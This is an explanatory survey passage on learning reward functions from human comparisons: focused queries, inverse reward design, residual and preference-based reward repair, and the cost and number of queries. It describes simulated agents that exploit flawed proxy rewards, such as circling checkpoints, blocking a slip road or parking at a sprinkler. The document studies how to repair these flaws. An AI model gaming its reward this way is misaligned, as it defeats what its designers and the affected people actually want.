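A robot can sometimes work out from earlier teaching which feature to ask about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person first gives demonstrations by guiding a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. If the person always keeps the cup upright but pays less attention to a nearby laptop, the cup's tilt will hardly vary between demonstrations, while its distance from the laptop will vary a lot. The robot compares the variation in each feature with what it would expect if the person were controlling that feature and if they were not.

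High variation in the demonstrations could mean either that the person doesn't care about the laptop or that they care but didn't manage to show it. The demonstrations are equally likely either way, so the robot has to ask. In that work, it asks for more demonstrations, which requires more effort from someone who has already struggled to convey the feature.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, later replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot works in four steps:

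1. It sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. A language model decides which are irrelevant to the task.
2. It corrects its belief about the weights. It keeps what the demonstrations taught it about the well-taught features, flattens its belief about the poorly taught ones so that no value is favoured in advance, and pulls the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero.
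3. It chooses the pair of runs with the highest information gain. Since most of its remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, it tends to choose runs that differ in them.
4. It tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on those when comparing the runs.

Flattening helps because demonstrations can leave a robot confident and wrong. If careless demonstrations had lowered the delivery robot's belief in the closeness hypothesis to 4%, it would again need three answers before it slowed down. If it recognised that the demonstrations had taught it little about closeness and reset the probability to 50%, it would slow down at once, and one answer would raise the probability to 77%. But the robot also discards good evidence whenever it mistakes a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one. Merker and colleagues found that such mistakes gave the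 robot a worse start, and that it recovered only as people answered its questions.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks, in which a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated demonstrator neglected one or two of the relevant ones. The baseline was the standard method, which also chose questions by information gain but started from the uncorrected belief. To score each method, they used its learned reward to pick the 20 best runs from a test set, then calculated the true reward of those runs. Averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, starting from the corrected belief scored 13.0% higher than the baseline after 5 answers and 11.3% higher after 10. The largest gain was 30.8%, after 4 answers on the stove task, when the demonstrator had neglected both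 the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from discarding misleading evidence about the poorly taught ones.

### What an answer about one feature leaves out

The instruction to focus on certain features worked less well in these simulations. When the demonstrator had neglected one feature, scores with the instruction peaked after a few answers and then declined. On both tasks, the standard method scored lower with the instruction than without it.

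A person who looks only at distance will choose the run that stays further from people, whether it takes one second longer or a minute longer. The answer shows that distance matters but not how much speed to give up for it. The robot's formula treats the other features as having no effect on the answer, so comparing two runs that are equally far from people would yield no information, however much they differed in speed.

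The decline also has a mathematical cause. The method requires the squares of all the weights to add up to no more than 1, so when one weight grows, others may have to shrink. Suppose the robot had correctly learned a weight of 0.8 for speed, and answers about distance then raised the weight for distance to 0.9. The weight for speed could then be at most 0.44, about half the weight for distance, although nobody had compared the two. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction to cover more features as the robot becomes more certain about the first ones, but they have not tested when or how to do this.

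### The study with twelve people

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people answer questions about simulated runs of the coffee task. Each person worked under all four conditions, with the belief corrected or uncorrected and with or without the instruction. In each condition, they answered ten questions to correct how the robot treated the laptop and ten to correct how it treated a person nearby.

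Both the corrected belief and the instruction significantly improved the learned reward after ten answers. Each helped about equally on its own, and together they improved the reward by more than the sum of their separate effects. Partial eta squared, the share of variation an effect explains after excluding variation explained by the other effects, was 0.92 for the belief and 0.87 for the instruction. People also found questions with the instruction easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. However, they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four combinations showed no significant preference.

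The instruction helped real people even with the uncorrected belief, although it had hindered simulated people in that case. One likely reason is that the simulated person considered every feature when given no instruction. Real people probably overlook some features, so telling them where to look can improve their answers enough to outweigh the lost information about trade-offs.

These effects are large, but the study made the problem easier than it would be in use. Before each condition, the researchers told participants the robot's four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. They also showed participants three good runs. A participant asked to focus on the laptop therefore knew the right answer was usually the run further from it. The study measures how well the method recovers a reward the researchers assigned, not whether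 it can discover what people want. The robot also received the correct sorting of features instead of inferring it, and everyone started from the same simulated demonstrations.

The researchers compared the effort of answering questions with the effort reported in their earlier study, in which 12 other people guided a real robot arm after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. Both groups rated their workload from 0 to 100 on the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire.

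| Measure | Comparisons with the instruction | Physical demonstrations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Comparisons clearly required less physical effort. The difference in overall workload was not significant, and most of it disappeared when the researchers left out physical demand. With 12 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. The groups also did different amounts of work. For each feature, one group answered ten questions on a screen and the other gave three demonstrations, so the figures do not show which method takes less effort from a person for the same improvement in the robot. Within the comparison study, the instruction lowered overall workload from about 25 to about 17.

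### When directing becomes leading

An instruction to focus on a feature can remind people of something they care about but would have overlooked. It can also lead them to express a preference they do not have. Suppose the delivery robot asks someone who is indifferent to noise to focus on noise. Since they are meant to judge on noise alone, they may pick the quieter run out of politeness, and the robot will wrongly learn that quietness matters to them. The study with 12 people could not detect this because the researchers had told participants to care about every feature the robot named.

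There is evidence that the way researchers ask affects the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways to make people's choices fit the formula that the learning algorithm assumes: showing people the quantities in the formula, training them to follow it, and changing the wording of the question. Changing the wording had a significant effect only for some formulas in some settings. Such methods can make answers easier to learn from, but a better fit to the formula doesn't show that the learned reward is closer to what people wanted before they were trained.

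In the earlier robot study, people who heard which feature the robot was unsure about controlled the other features less carefully in their demonstrations. Li and colleagues, however, found no sign that talking to GPT-4 had changed people's later judgements when they compared these with the judgements of people who had written descriptions instead. With only 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, this comparison would probably miss a small shift. GPT-4 also had not asked anyone to set their other concerns aside.

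A robot can reduce the risk of leading people by first asking whether the feature matters to them, as Merker and colleagues suggest in their earlier paper, and by accepting "no" as an answer. It can later show some of the same pairs without the instruction and ask which run is better overall. If the person now chooses differently, the robot should not assume that either answer is right, because they may have overlooked the feature again or decided that something else matters more. It can point out the difference between the runs and ask them to weigh everything together. Their answer would also help the robot learn how much speed the extra distance is worth.

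## Can a faulty reward function be repaired instead of learned anew?

The delivery robot passed too close to people, but its reward for speed was still useful. Without it, the robot would need many answers just to relearn that people want their parcels soon. Most rewards that designers write contain useful information of this kind, even when they lead to bad behaviour. Some researchers treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer meant, while others keep it and learn a correction to add to it.

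### The written reward as evidence

Designers usually picture a few situations, write a reward that produces good behaviour in them, and stop there. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, conclude that an agent should trust the reward in those situations and doubt it elsewhere. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if it leads to behaviour that is truly good in the training environment:

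P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return, in training, of the behaviour that the proxy produces)

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer could have rewarded either speed alone or both speed and distance from people, and chose speed alone. The robot starts with a 50% probability that closeness matters. If the designer tested the robot in a building full of people, the speed reward produced the fast, close run. With β = 1, a designer who minded closeness would have chosen that reward 12% of the time, and one who cared only about speed would have chosen it 73% of the time, so the probability that closeness matters falls to 14%. If the designer tested the robot in an empty building, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour, so the choice gives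 no evidence about closeness and the probability stays at 50%.

The robot still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their agent plan for the worst case. It samples plausible rewards and picks the run whose lowest return across the sample is highest. The fast run returns 2 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, while the slow run returns 1 and 2, so a robot that considers both hypotheses goes slowly. It does so even if the second hypothesis has a probability of only 20%, although the fast run then has the higher average return.

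The experiments used a grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The designer's training map had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test map. An agent that took the proxy literally would drive through the lava, whereas the agent using inverse reward design reliably went around it. In a harder version, the agent had no lava sensor, only 50 measurements per square that varied with the terrain. It still avoided the lava when the designer had fitted the proxy to those measurements. It did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, since the classifier could misclassify lava as a target.

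Worst-case planning makes an agent avoid anything unfamiliar, including things people would have liked, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who gave this example, expected that agents would have to ask the designer further questions.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed such questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. Their algorithm offers the designer a small set of reward functions and asks which one leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The designer can answer by looking at the behaviour each reward produces. The algorithm chooses the set with the highest information gain and updates its belief with the formula above.

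In their example, a designer builds an agent that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She gives the agent a weight of −1 per dollar and −5 per stop. When it picks the right flight, which costs $7, she considers the job done. Later it buys her a cheap overnight flight, because she never thought to penalise those. A good question would have asked her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops, one of which buys a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She would prefer the $7 flight to either, but the agent could learn from her choice of the $8 flight that she minds flying overnight.

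A designer who picks the best reward from a complete list reveals only which behaviour is best in training. Comparing a few rewards at a time can also reveal how she ranks worse behaviours, one of which may be the best available in another environment. Mindermann and colleagues also let the designer set the weight of one or two features while the rest stay fixed, as if moving a slider and watching the agent's behaviour change.

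In simulations of flight shopping and grid navigation, even small sets of rewards picked at random did better than the complete list, with the agent losing less reward in new environments after as few as five questions. Choosing the sets by information gain improved the results much further. The algorithm could also learn a reward with hundreds of interactions between features from questions about simple weighted sums. But a program gave all the answers, using the same formula and β that the algorithm assumed.

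If a feature is missing from the training environment, its weight does not affect the behaviour there, so the designer's choices cannot reveal it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that a designer writes separately for several environments, which gives each feature more chances to appear. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines active questions with cautious planning. All these methods require working out how the agent would behave under many rewards, which is practical on a small grid but takes a lot of computation in a complex environment.

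### Adding a correction

It is simpler to keep the written reward and train a neural network to correct it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write the reward as

r̂(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a)

The prior reward r₀ can be a designer's guess, a function written by a language model, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. It stays fixed while the correction r′ learns from comparisons through the usual cross-entropy loss. The correction network takes the value of r₀ as an input, and its output stays between −1 and 1. Cao and colleagues also tried training a single network on demonstrations and then on comparisons. On a button-pressing task, the resulting agent stalled at 20% success, while the agent with a separate correction reached 100%.

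In further simulated tests, agents trained on the prior reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and the correction raised this to 100%. The correction still reached 100% when the researchers reversed the sign of the prior, apparently because the network learned that lower values of r₀ went with preferred behaviour. On a real robot arm picking up an object and carrying it to a target, the method succeeded in 85% of attempts after 600,000 steps of simulated training, while a method that learned its reward from scratch had never succeeded.

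A program gave the answers in all these experiments. In a separate test, five volunteers gave 400 answers about opening a window, and the correction again led to faster learning. But the screen showed them the total reward of each clip as a rough guide, so the test does not measure how well they would have judged without it.

Most of these priors led the robot towards the goal, for instance by rewarding its hand for approaching the object. Repair is harder when the written reward leads the agent to exploit a flaw, because its runs may then contain little behavior that people want.

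### Two repairs for the same answer

Suppose a racing agent earns points for passing checkpoints. Its proxy reward gives 10 to a run that circles through the same checkpoints and 6 to a run that finishes the race slowly. A person compares the two runs and prefers the slow finish. The correction can lower the circling run's reward by 5 or raise the slow finish's by 5. Either way, the slow finish ends up ahead by 1, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the person's answer a probability of 73%, and the usual loss is the same for both repairs.

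They differ on runs that nobody has compared yet, such as a fast finish to which the proxy gives 8:

| Run | Proxy reward | After lowering circling | After raising the slow finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Slow finish | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Fast finish, not yet compared | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Run the agent would choose | Circling | Fast finish | Slow finish |

If the correction lowers the reward for circling, the agent tries the fast finish next. If it instead raises the reward for the slow finish, the agent copies the behavior the person just preferred and may never find out that it could do better.

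The third run could also be another exploit. The agent would then try it, a person would reject it, and the next correction would lower its reward too. This does little harm in a simulator, but on a real road each new exploit could hurt someone before anyone rejected it.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a method that favours lowering the rejected run. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) starts with a proxy reward and a reference policy, which might imitate a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

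1. The agent trains on the proxy reward plus the current correction g, which is zero in the first round.
2. The algorithm records runs of the trained agent and of the reference policy.
3. A person compares each of the agent's runs with each of the reference policy's runs.
4. The algorithm fits a new correction to all the answers so far and adds it to the original proxy.

The reference policy gives people something to compare with the agent's own behavior. If the racing agent has learned to circle, comparing two of its runs shows only which way of circling people dislike less, while comparing one of them with a reference run that finishes slowly shows that people would rather it didn't circle at all.

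The correction applies to individual steps, and g(A) is its total over run A. The algorithm chooses g to minimise

loss(g) = L_pref + λ₁ L₊ + λ₂ L₋

- L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss, calculated for the proxy plus g. It makes the repaired reward fit the answers.
- L₊ is the average of g(A)² + g(B)² over the pairs that the original proxy ranked as the person did. It discourages changes where the proxy was already right.
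- L₋ is the average of g(preferred run)² over the other pairs. It discourages raising the preferred run but puts no penalty on lowering the rejected one.

In the racing example, the proxy ranked circling above the slow finish, so the pair belongs in L₋. Lowering the reward for circling by 5 adds nothing to that term, while raising the reward for the slow finish by 5 adds 25λ₂ to the loss. Suppose the agent then tries the fast finish and the person prefers it to the slow one. The proxy had already ranked them correctly, with rewards of 8 and 6, so L₊ now penalizes changing either reward.

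This loss suits a proxy that rewards bad behaviour too much, a flaw that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the source of most known cases of reward hacking. It still permits raising a reward. They set λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of pairs the proxy ranked correctly, so both penalties weaken as such pairs accumulate, and the answers can eventually outweigh them.

### Tests in four simulations

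Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks in which an agent trained on the proxy is known to go wrong.

| Task | What the agent does under the proxy | Reference policy | Answers per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Keeps strict rules when infections are low, since the proxy omits their political cost | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetes patient | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
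| Steering autonomous cars onto a motorway | Blocks the slip road to keep the average speed high | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Stays at a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

They compared PBRR with five other methods. One learned a reward from scratch, much as Christiano and colleagues did, but could also include runs of the reference policy in its comparisons. Another was the residual reward model of Cao and colleagues. A third trained the agent on the unrepaired proxy and penalized it for behaving differently from the reference policy. The last two also used that penalty, one with a reward learned from scratch and the other with a learned correction.

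After two rounds of answers, PBRR earned substantially more true reward than all five other methods on every task except traffic control, where it only matched the method that learned from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every other method on every task, and it always did better than its reference policy.

These results average only three independent runs (random seeds) of each experiment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more runs, with fewer rounds on every task except the tomato grid. PBRR was significantly better than every other method in at least one round on three tasks, but again not in traffic control. Once PBRR had received its first answers, no other method was significantly better on any task.

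The tomato grid shows how the other methods went wrong. People preferred runs that visited more tomatoes, and from those preferences the method that learned from scratch produced a reward for standing on a tomato rather than for watering a new one. The agent found one tomato and stayed there. The residual model started from the proxy reward, which drew the agent to the sprinkler, so people only ever compared runs that headed for it. They preferred the runs that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for those tomatoes, and the agent never explored the upper half of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the residual model worked on robot arms because its priors already led to useful behaviour.

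PBRR became less stable and earned less reward on all four tasks when its three-term loss was replaced with the usual one. On the grid, the correction learned with the usual loss raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy watered, and the agent went to those and ignored others, just as the racing agent would copy the slow finish. Even with the three-term loss, the residual models were less efficient than PBRR, except in traffic control. PBRR therefore seems to need both the three-term loss and the comparisons with a reference policy. Removing only L₊ or only L₋ hurt performance on just two tasks, pandemic control and insulin dosing.

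PBRR worked about as well with an untrained reference policy that behaved at random as with a good one. With a random proxy, however, it could not reach near-optimal behaviour on the tomato grid, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning from scratch if the proxy contains no information about the goal. PBRR also repaired proxies that gave too little reward to good behaviour, which its loss is not designed for, although it needed more answers on the tomato grid.

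### What the guarantees cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the cumulative regret of one version of the method grows no faster than about √T, where T is the number of rounds. After four times as many rounds, the bound on the total loss only doubles, so the average loss per round halves. This matches an earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues, which learns without a proxy, up to constant factors. The proof assumes that:

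- the return is a weighted sum of known features, and both the weights and the features are bounded
- people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model
- the effects of each action are either known or can be learned for a finite set of states and actions.

The version in the proof keeps a list of policies that could still be the best, given the answers so far, and measures the uncertainty about the difference between each pair. It compares the agent with the reference policy only if both are on the list and the uncertainty for that pair is more than 1/C₁ times the highest for any pair, where C₁ is at least 1. Otherwise, it shows the most uncertain pair.

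The researchers could not feasibly maintain such a list for the four tasks, so they set C₁ to 0, which makes the method always use the reference policy. The bound does not cover this version, and in general it could not, because both policies shown count towards the regret. If the reference policy falls short of the best by a fixed amount, it adds that amount in every round, and the total grows in proportion to T.

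In tests on three tiny artificial problems, each with six states and three actions, the version with the bound had regret that grew more slowly than √T in the later rounds. However, the tests had to use much narrower confidence limits than the theorem requires, because with the full limits the algorithm never ruled out any policy.

They also prove that, in the version that always uses the reference policy, if retraining leaves the agent's policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy by the true reward. The agent's policy is the best possible under the repaired reward, so by that reward none of its runs falls further short of the best than any of the reference policy's runs. If the repaired reward ranks every pair as people did, the same holds by the true reward, and therefore also on average.

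For this to work, people must compare every run the agent could produce with every run the reference policy could produce. They must judge each run by how far it falls short of the best available (its segment regret), not by its total reward, and they must make no errors. The repaired reward must reproduce all their answers, and training must find the best policy for that reward. The experiments did not meet these conditions, because they used noisy answers based on total reward and only a sample of runs. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent's policy will ever stop changing.

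A guarantee relative to the reference policy is only as strong as that policy. If the reference policy is untrained, the guarantee is only that the agent will do no worse than one acting at random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the repair removes reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) defines it. Under that definition, optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy counts as hacking only if the resulting agent does worse than the reference policy. An agent that beats a poor reference policy could therefore still be exploiting a smaller flaw in its reward function.

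### Flaws that the comparisons do not show

Nobody has yet tested PBRR with people. Instead, a program calculated the true reward of each run and gave noisy answers based on the totals. In the pandemic task, a person would have to compare whole sequences of 192 decisions, 6,241 times per round. Even if people could do that, they would make errors. When the researchers made the program's answers twice as noisy on the tomato grid, the results got worse. The researchers also tuned the networks that learned the rewards, for both PBRR and its competitors, on comparisons that included runs of an agent trained on the true reward. Someone with only a faulty proxy would not have such an agent.

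Even perfect answers can leave a flaw in place. Suppose there is a fourth way to race, a careful finish, which people would like best but the proxy scores at only 5. After the first repair, the agent chooses the fast finish, which scores 8, and people prefer it to the slow one. The proxy already ranks those two correctly, so the algorithm makes no further repair. The agent never tries the careful finish, so people are never asked about it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example of this kind, in which the agent ends up better than the reference policy but not as good as it could be. Showing people the most uncertain pair could expose the mistake, but the version they tested never does so.

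The same can happen when both policies share a fault. If the delivery robot and its reference policy both pass close to people, the answers can correct the robot's speed or route, but they contain no evidence about how close it should pass.

Further training can also lead an agent to behave in ways that people have not compared. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair, results stayed as good or improved in traffic and pandemic control, but in insulin dosing the agent eventually got worse as measured by the true reward. They advise training a new agent for only as long as during the repair. A team that wants to train for longer should first collect new comparisons of what the agent does after the extra training, since the earlier answers may not cover that behaviour.

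## What does a question cost, and when is it worth asking?

A preference query takes a person's time and effort, which someone usually pays for. The agent may also have to wait for the answer, and finding a good pair to compare takes computation. An agent can often reduce one of these demands only by increasing another, for instance by searching longer for each pair so that people have fewer pairs to judge.

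Christiano and colleagues reported that people took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. At that rate, 700 answers about a simulated robot take 35 minutes to an hour, and 5,500 answers about an Atari game take five to eight hours. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, 5,500 five-second answers cost about $150. If people instead needed ten minutes to compare two long reports, 5,500 answers would cost about $18,000.

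Effort depends on more than time. In Merker and colleagues' study, naming the feature to focus on lowered the workload people reported. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues cite InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, as an example of how hard it is to collect human feedback in bulk (*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, 2023). InstructGPT learned from only about 30,000 pieces of feedback, a tiny amount compared with the internet-scale text used to train its base model. At one minute each, those pieces would still have taken 500 hours.

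Delay matters most when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. If the agent acts much faster than people can respond, it cannot get an answer about each action in time. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that keeping a person on call has a cost even while the agent has nothing to ask.

### When an AI model answers instead

AI judges, now the default for language models, remove most of the human effort and delay, leaving computation as the main cost. They also weaken the case for choosing pairs carefully, because an agent with a cheap judge could ask many more random questions in the time Oh and colleagues' active method took for one round.

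An easily obtained answer is useful only if it reflects what people want. Suppose the delivery robot gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that closeness matters, and an AI judge has an assumed 10% chance of being wrong about this. Suppose also that the judge makes the same mistake in every answer, so the robot can learn the judge's opinion perfectly but cannot average out the error. The robot's expected return would then rise from 1.60 to at most 1.88, however many answers it collected. If it knew for certain what people wanted, the return would be 2.00. To gain the remaining 0.12, it needs answers from people or another source that doesn't share the judge's mistake.

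The judge's mistake can also make the robot stop asking. If the judge reports that closeness doesn't matter, the robot's belief that it does falls to 3%. A single human answer could not then change what the robot does, so the robot would not ask for one. People therefore need to check some of the judge's answers even when those answers leave the agent confident.

### Asking in batches

In robotics, an agent that uses volume removal to choose one question at a time may keep a person waiting for each question longer than they take to answer it. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), the agent chooses ten pairs at once and updates its belief only after it has all ten answers.

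The ten highest-scoring pairs would often be nearly the same question. In the most effective of the four selection methods tested, the agent starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs from a prepared pool of 500,000. It finds the two that are most alike, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left. The table shows the average time the computer took per question.

| Simulated task | One question at a time | Batches of ten |
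|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 s | 5.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 177.4 s | 4.1 s |
| Getting a car up a hill | 96.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Swimming | 188.9 s | 4.1 s |
| Tossing a ball | 149.3 s | 3.9 s |

At these speeds, 150 questions about driving would mean 3.3 hours of waiting if asked one at a time, but 14 minutes if asked in batches. Part of the difference comes from the prepared pool, since the one-at-a-time method searched for new pairs from scratch. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this, but argue that batches would still be much faster if both methods used the pool.

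An agent that asks questions in batches cannot use each answer to choose the next question. On an artificial problem with noisy simulated answers, the agent needed the fewest questions when it asked one at a time, more when it asked in batches, and the most when it asked at random. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker for batches. With batches of ten, the agent may need up to ten times as many questions to be sure of removing the same volume, because the proof allows for nine questions in each batch being useless. The loss was much smaller in the simulations. On the landing and tossing tasks, batches did better than single questions, probably because the search for single questions settled on poor pairs.

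Ten people also answered 150 questions chosen in batches. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that the method can work with people but not how many of their answers it wasted.

Batches have another advantage when the agent is learning what a group of people prefers, because several people can answer at once. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and making them larger, since the first few answers change the agent's belief most.

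### How many answers are enough?

The number of answers an agent needs depends on what it must learn from them. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) considers an agent that must learn a reward function that explains a person's preferences between all possible pairs of trajectories. Such a reward function could guide the agent in parts of the environment it has never visited, or after a move from a simulator to the real world.

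They start with a person who never makes a mistake. Suppose there are 10 states and 4 actions, so 40 combinations of state and action, and each trajectory has 10 steps. The reward for a combination may differ from step to step. If the agent has to fix all its questions in advance, it needs in the worst case to compare every combination with every other at each step:

10 × (40 × 39) / 2 = 7,800 questions.

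If the agent can choose each question after seeing the previous answers, it can skip many of these comparisons. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, so the agent only has to sort the 40 combinations at each step. This takes about 10 × 40 × log₂ 40, or 2,100, comparisons, ignoring a constant factor. Choosing questions this way saves more comparisons as the problem gets larger.

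Drago and colleagues prove that leaving out a single necessary question can, in the worst case, produce an error as large as the full range of the reward. That question might compare the two trajectories the person thinks differ most, and the agent would not know which is better. The result applies to perfectly consistent answers, which show the order of two options but not the size of the gap between them.

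These numbers also depend on the return being the sum of the rewards for the individual steps. If a person could value each whole trajectory arbitrarily, the agent would have to include every trajectory in at least one question. The example has 40¹⁰ trajectories, or about ten thousand trillion.

Real answers are noisy. For answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model, Drago and colleagues describe a method that needs at most about

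S⁴A⁴H ln(1/δ) / (ε²V²)

answers, ignoring constants and smaller factors, provided the range of rewards is not too large. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. The method finds the reward to within an error of ε, except with probability δ. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of answers. V is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the pairs in the agent's questions, where p is the probability that the person prefers the first option. It is at most 0.25, when every pair is an even choice. If the most lopsided pair has odds of 95 to 5, V is 0.0475 and the bound is 28 times higher.

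The best questions by this measure compare options that are close in reward. Answers measure a gap most precisely when it is small, because a person who nearly always gives the same answer reveals little about how large the gap is. Moderate differences were the most informative in the earlier example, but there the robot could exaggerate the difference between two runs to measure a single weight. Here the gap between two combinations is the unknown quantity, and the agent cannot stretch it. Drago and colleagues suggest that favoring close options may be a drawback of the Bradley–Terry model. The model relies on people noticing small differences, and the number of answers needed rises steeply if people hardly notice them.

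An agent that only has to act well often needs fewer answers. In the setting Sekhari and colleagues study, the agent faces a new situation in each of T rounds and may ask a person to compare two actions. It keeps every candidate preference function that still fits the answers reasonably well and works out the best action under each. If the best action is the same under all of them, the agent takes it without asking. Otherwise, it asks the person to compare two of these best actions.

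At first, the agent picks these two at random. Once its estimated losses reach a limit proportional to √T, it starts to favour the actions that it currently believes are best. Its cumulative regret counts the losses from both actions it shows, since a person may have to live with either. Up to constants and logarithms, and for a fixed number of actions,

cumulative regret ≤ min(√T, d/Δ)

number of questions ≤ min(T, d²/Δ²)

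Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and any other, across all situations. The eluder dimension d measures how often candidate reward models that agreed on all earlier situations can disagree on a new one. When the reward model is a weighted sum of features, d is roughly the number of weights.

If d is 10 and the gap is 0.5, the bound on the number of questions over 10,000 rounds is about 400. If the gap is 0.1, the bound is 10,000, so the agent may have to ask in every round. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any method with the best possible worst-case regret must, on some problems with small gaps, ask a number of questions proportional to the number of rounds.

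Sekhari and colleagues extend the method to tasks with several steps by running one copy of it for each step. The person compares two actions by how well things would go if the person took over afterwards. The agent can end up doing better than that person, because someone may recognise a better action that they would not have chosen themselves. These results are mathematical, and the researchers leave practical versions to future work.

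Both sets of bounds count questions but don't account for the burden of asking them. An agent that follows the second method will ask whenever two actions could each be best, even if choosing the wrong one would make almost no difference.

### What one answer is worth to the robot

The value of a question is the expected return with its answer minus the expected return without it. Before asking, the delivery robot would take the fast run, for an expected return of 1.60. There is a 39% chance that the person prefers the slow run. In that case the robot switches to it and expects 1.45. There is a 61% chance that the person prefers the fast run, which leaves the robot even more confident and with an expected return of 1.92. The average is

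0.39 × 1.45 + 0.61 × 1.92 ≈ 1.74.

The question is therefore worth 0.14, and the robot should ask it if the person's time is worth less than that. To make the comparison, someone has to express the value of that time in the same units as the robot's return.

If the robot knew which hypothesis was true, it would always choose the better run and get 2.00, so full knowledge is worth 0.40. The two kinds of person would almost certainly give different answers to the exaggerated pair described earlier, so asking about it would provide nearly all of that gain. This would justify spending up to 0.26 more on computation to find such a pair than to show the ordinary one.

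These values are for a single delivery, but the robot can use the answer again. If a question costs 10, the answer's total value covers that cost after 73 deliveries. A question may therefore be well worth asking for a new robot even if it isn't for one on its last day.

An answer has value only if it could change what the robot does. If the robot assigns the closeness hypothesis a probability below about 13%, even an answer in favour of the slow run leaves that probability below one third, and the robot still goes fast. If the probability is above about 75%, the robot goes slowly whatever the person says. An answer is worth the most, 0.41, when the probability is exactly one third and the robot has no preference between the runs.

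Several answers can be worth asking for when one is not. Suppose the belief is 10%. One answer for the slow run raises it to 27%, which doesn't change the robot's choice, but a second raises it to 54%. Two answers together are worth 0.09 per delivery. The robot needs the second only if the first favours the slow run, so asking one at a time would take 1.33 questions on average, compared with two if it asked them in a batch.

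The calculation depends on the robot's own belief, which may be wrong. If people do mind closeness, the robot that gives this a 10% chance loses 2 on every delivery. Two answers would have a 78% chance of correcting it, so they are worth about 1.55 per delivery, 17 times what the robot estimates. A robot that considered one question at a time would value the first at zero and never ask.

### Paying for rewards, then stopping

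Krueger and colleagues study this decision for an agent that earns a reward for every action but sees the reward only by paying a fixed cost c. The agent asks the person how good one action was instead of which of two is better, but its reason for asking is the same.

When the agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options, the best plan is to ask questions for a number of rounds and then stop for good. If it does not ask in one round, it starts the next with the same knowledge and one fewer round in which to use an answer, so a question that was not worth asking before is still not worth asking. This assumes that the rewards do not change over time. If people's preferences shift, or the robot moves to a new building, it may have good reason to start asking again.

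Having to pay for observations makes learning harder. An ordinary learner's worst-case loss grows like the square root of the number of rounds, while the loss of a learner that pays for each observation grows like the two-thirds power. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 for the ordinary learner and 10,000 for the paying one. When two options are similar, the ordinary learner loses little by trying the worse one to tell them apart, but the paying learner is still charged the full price for every observation.

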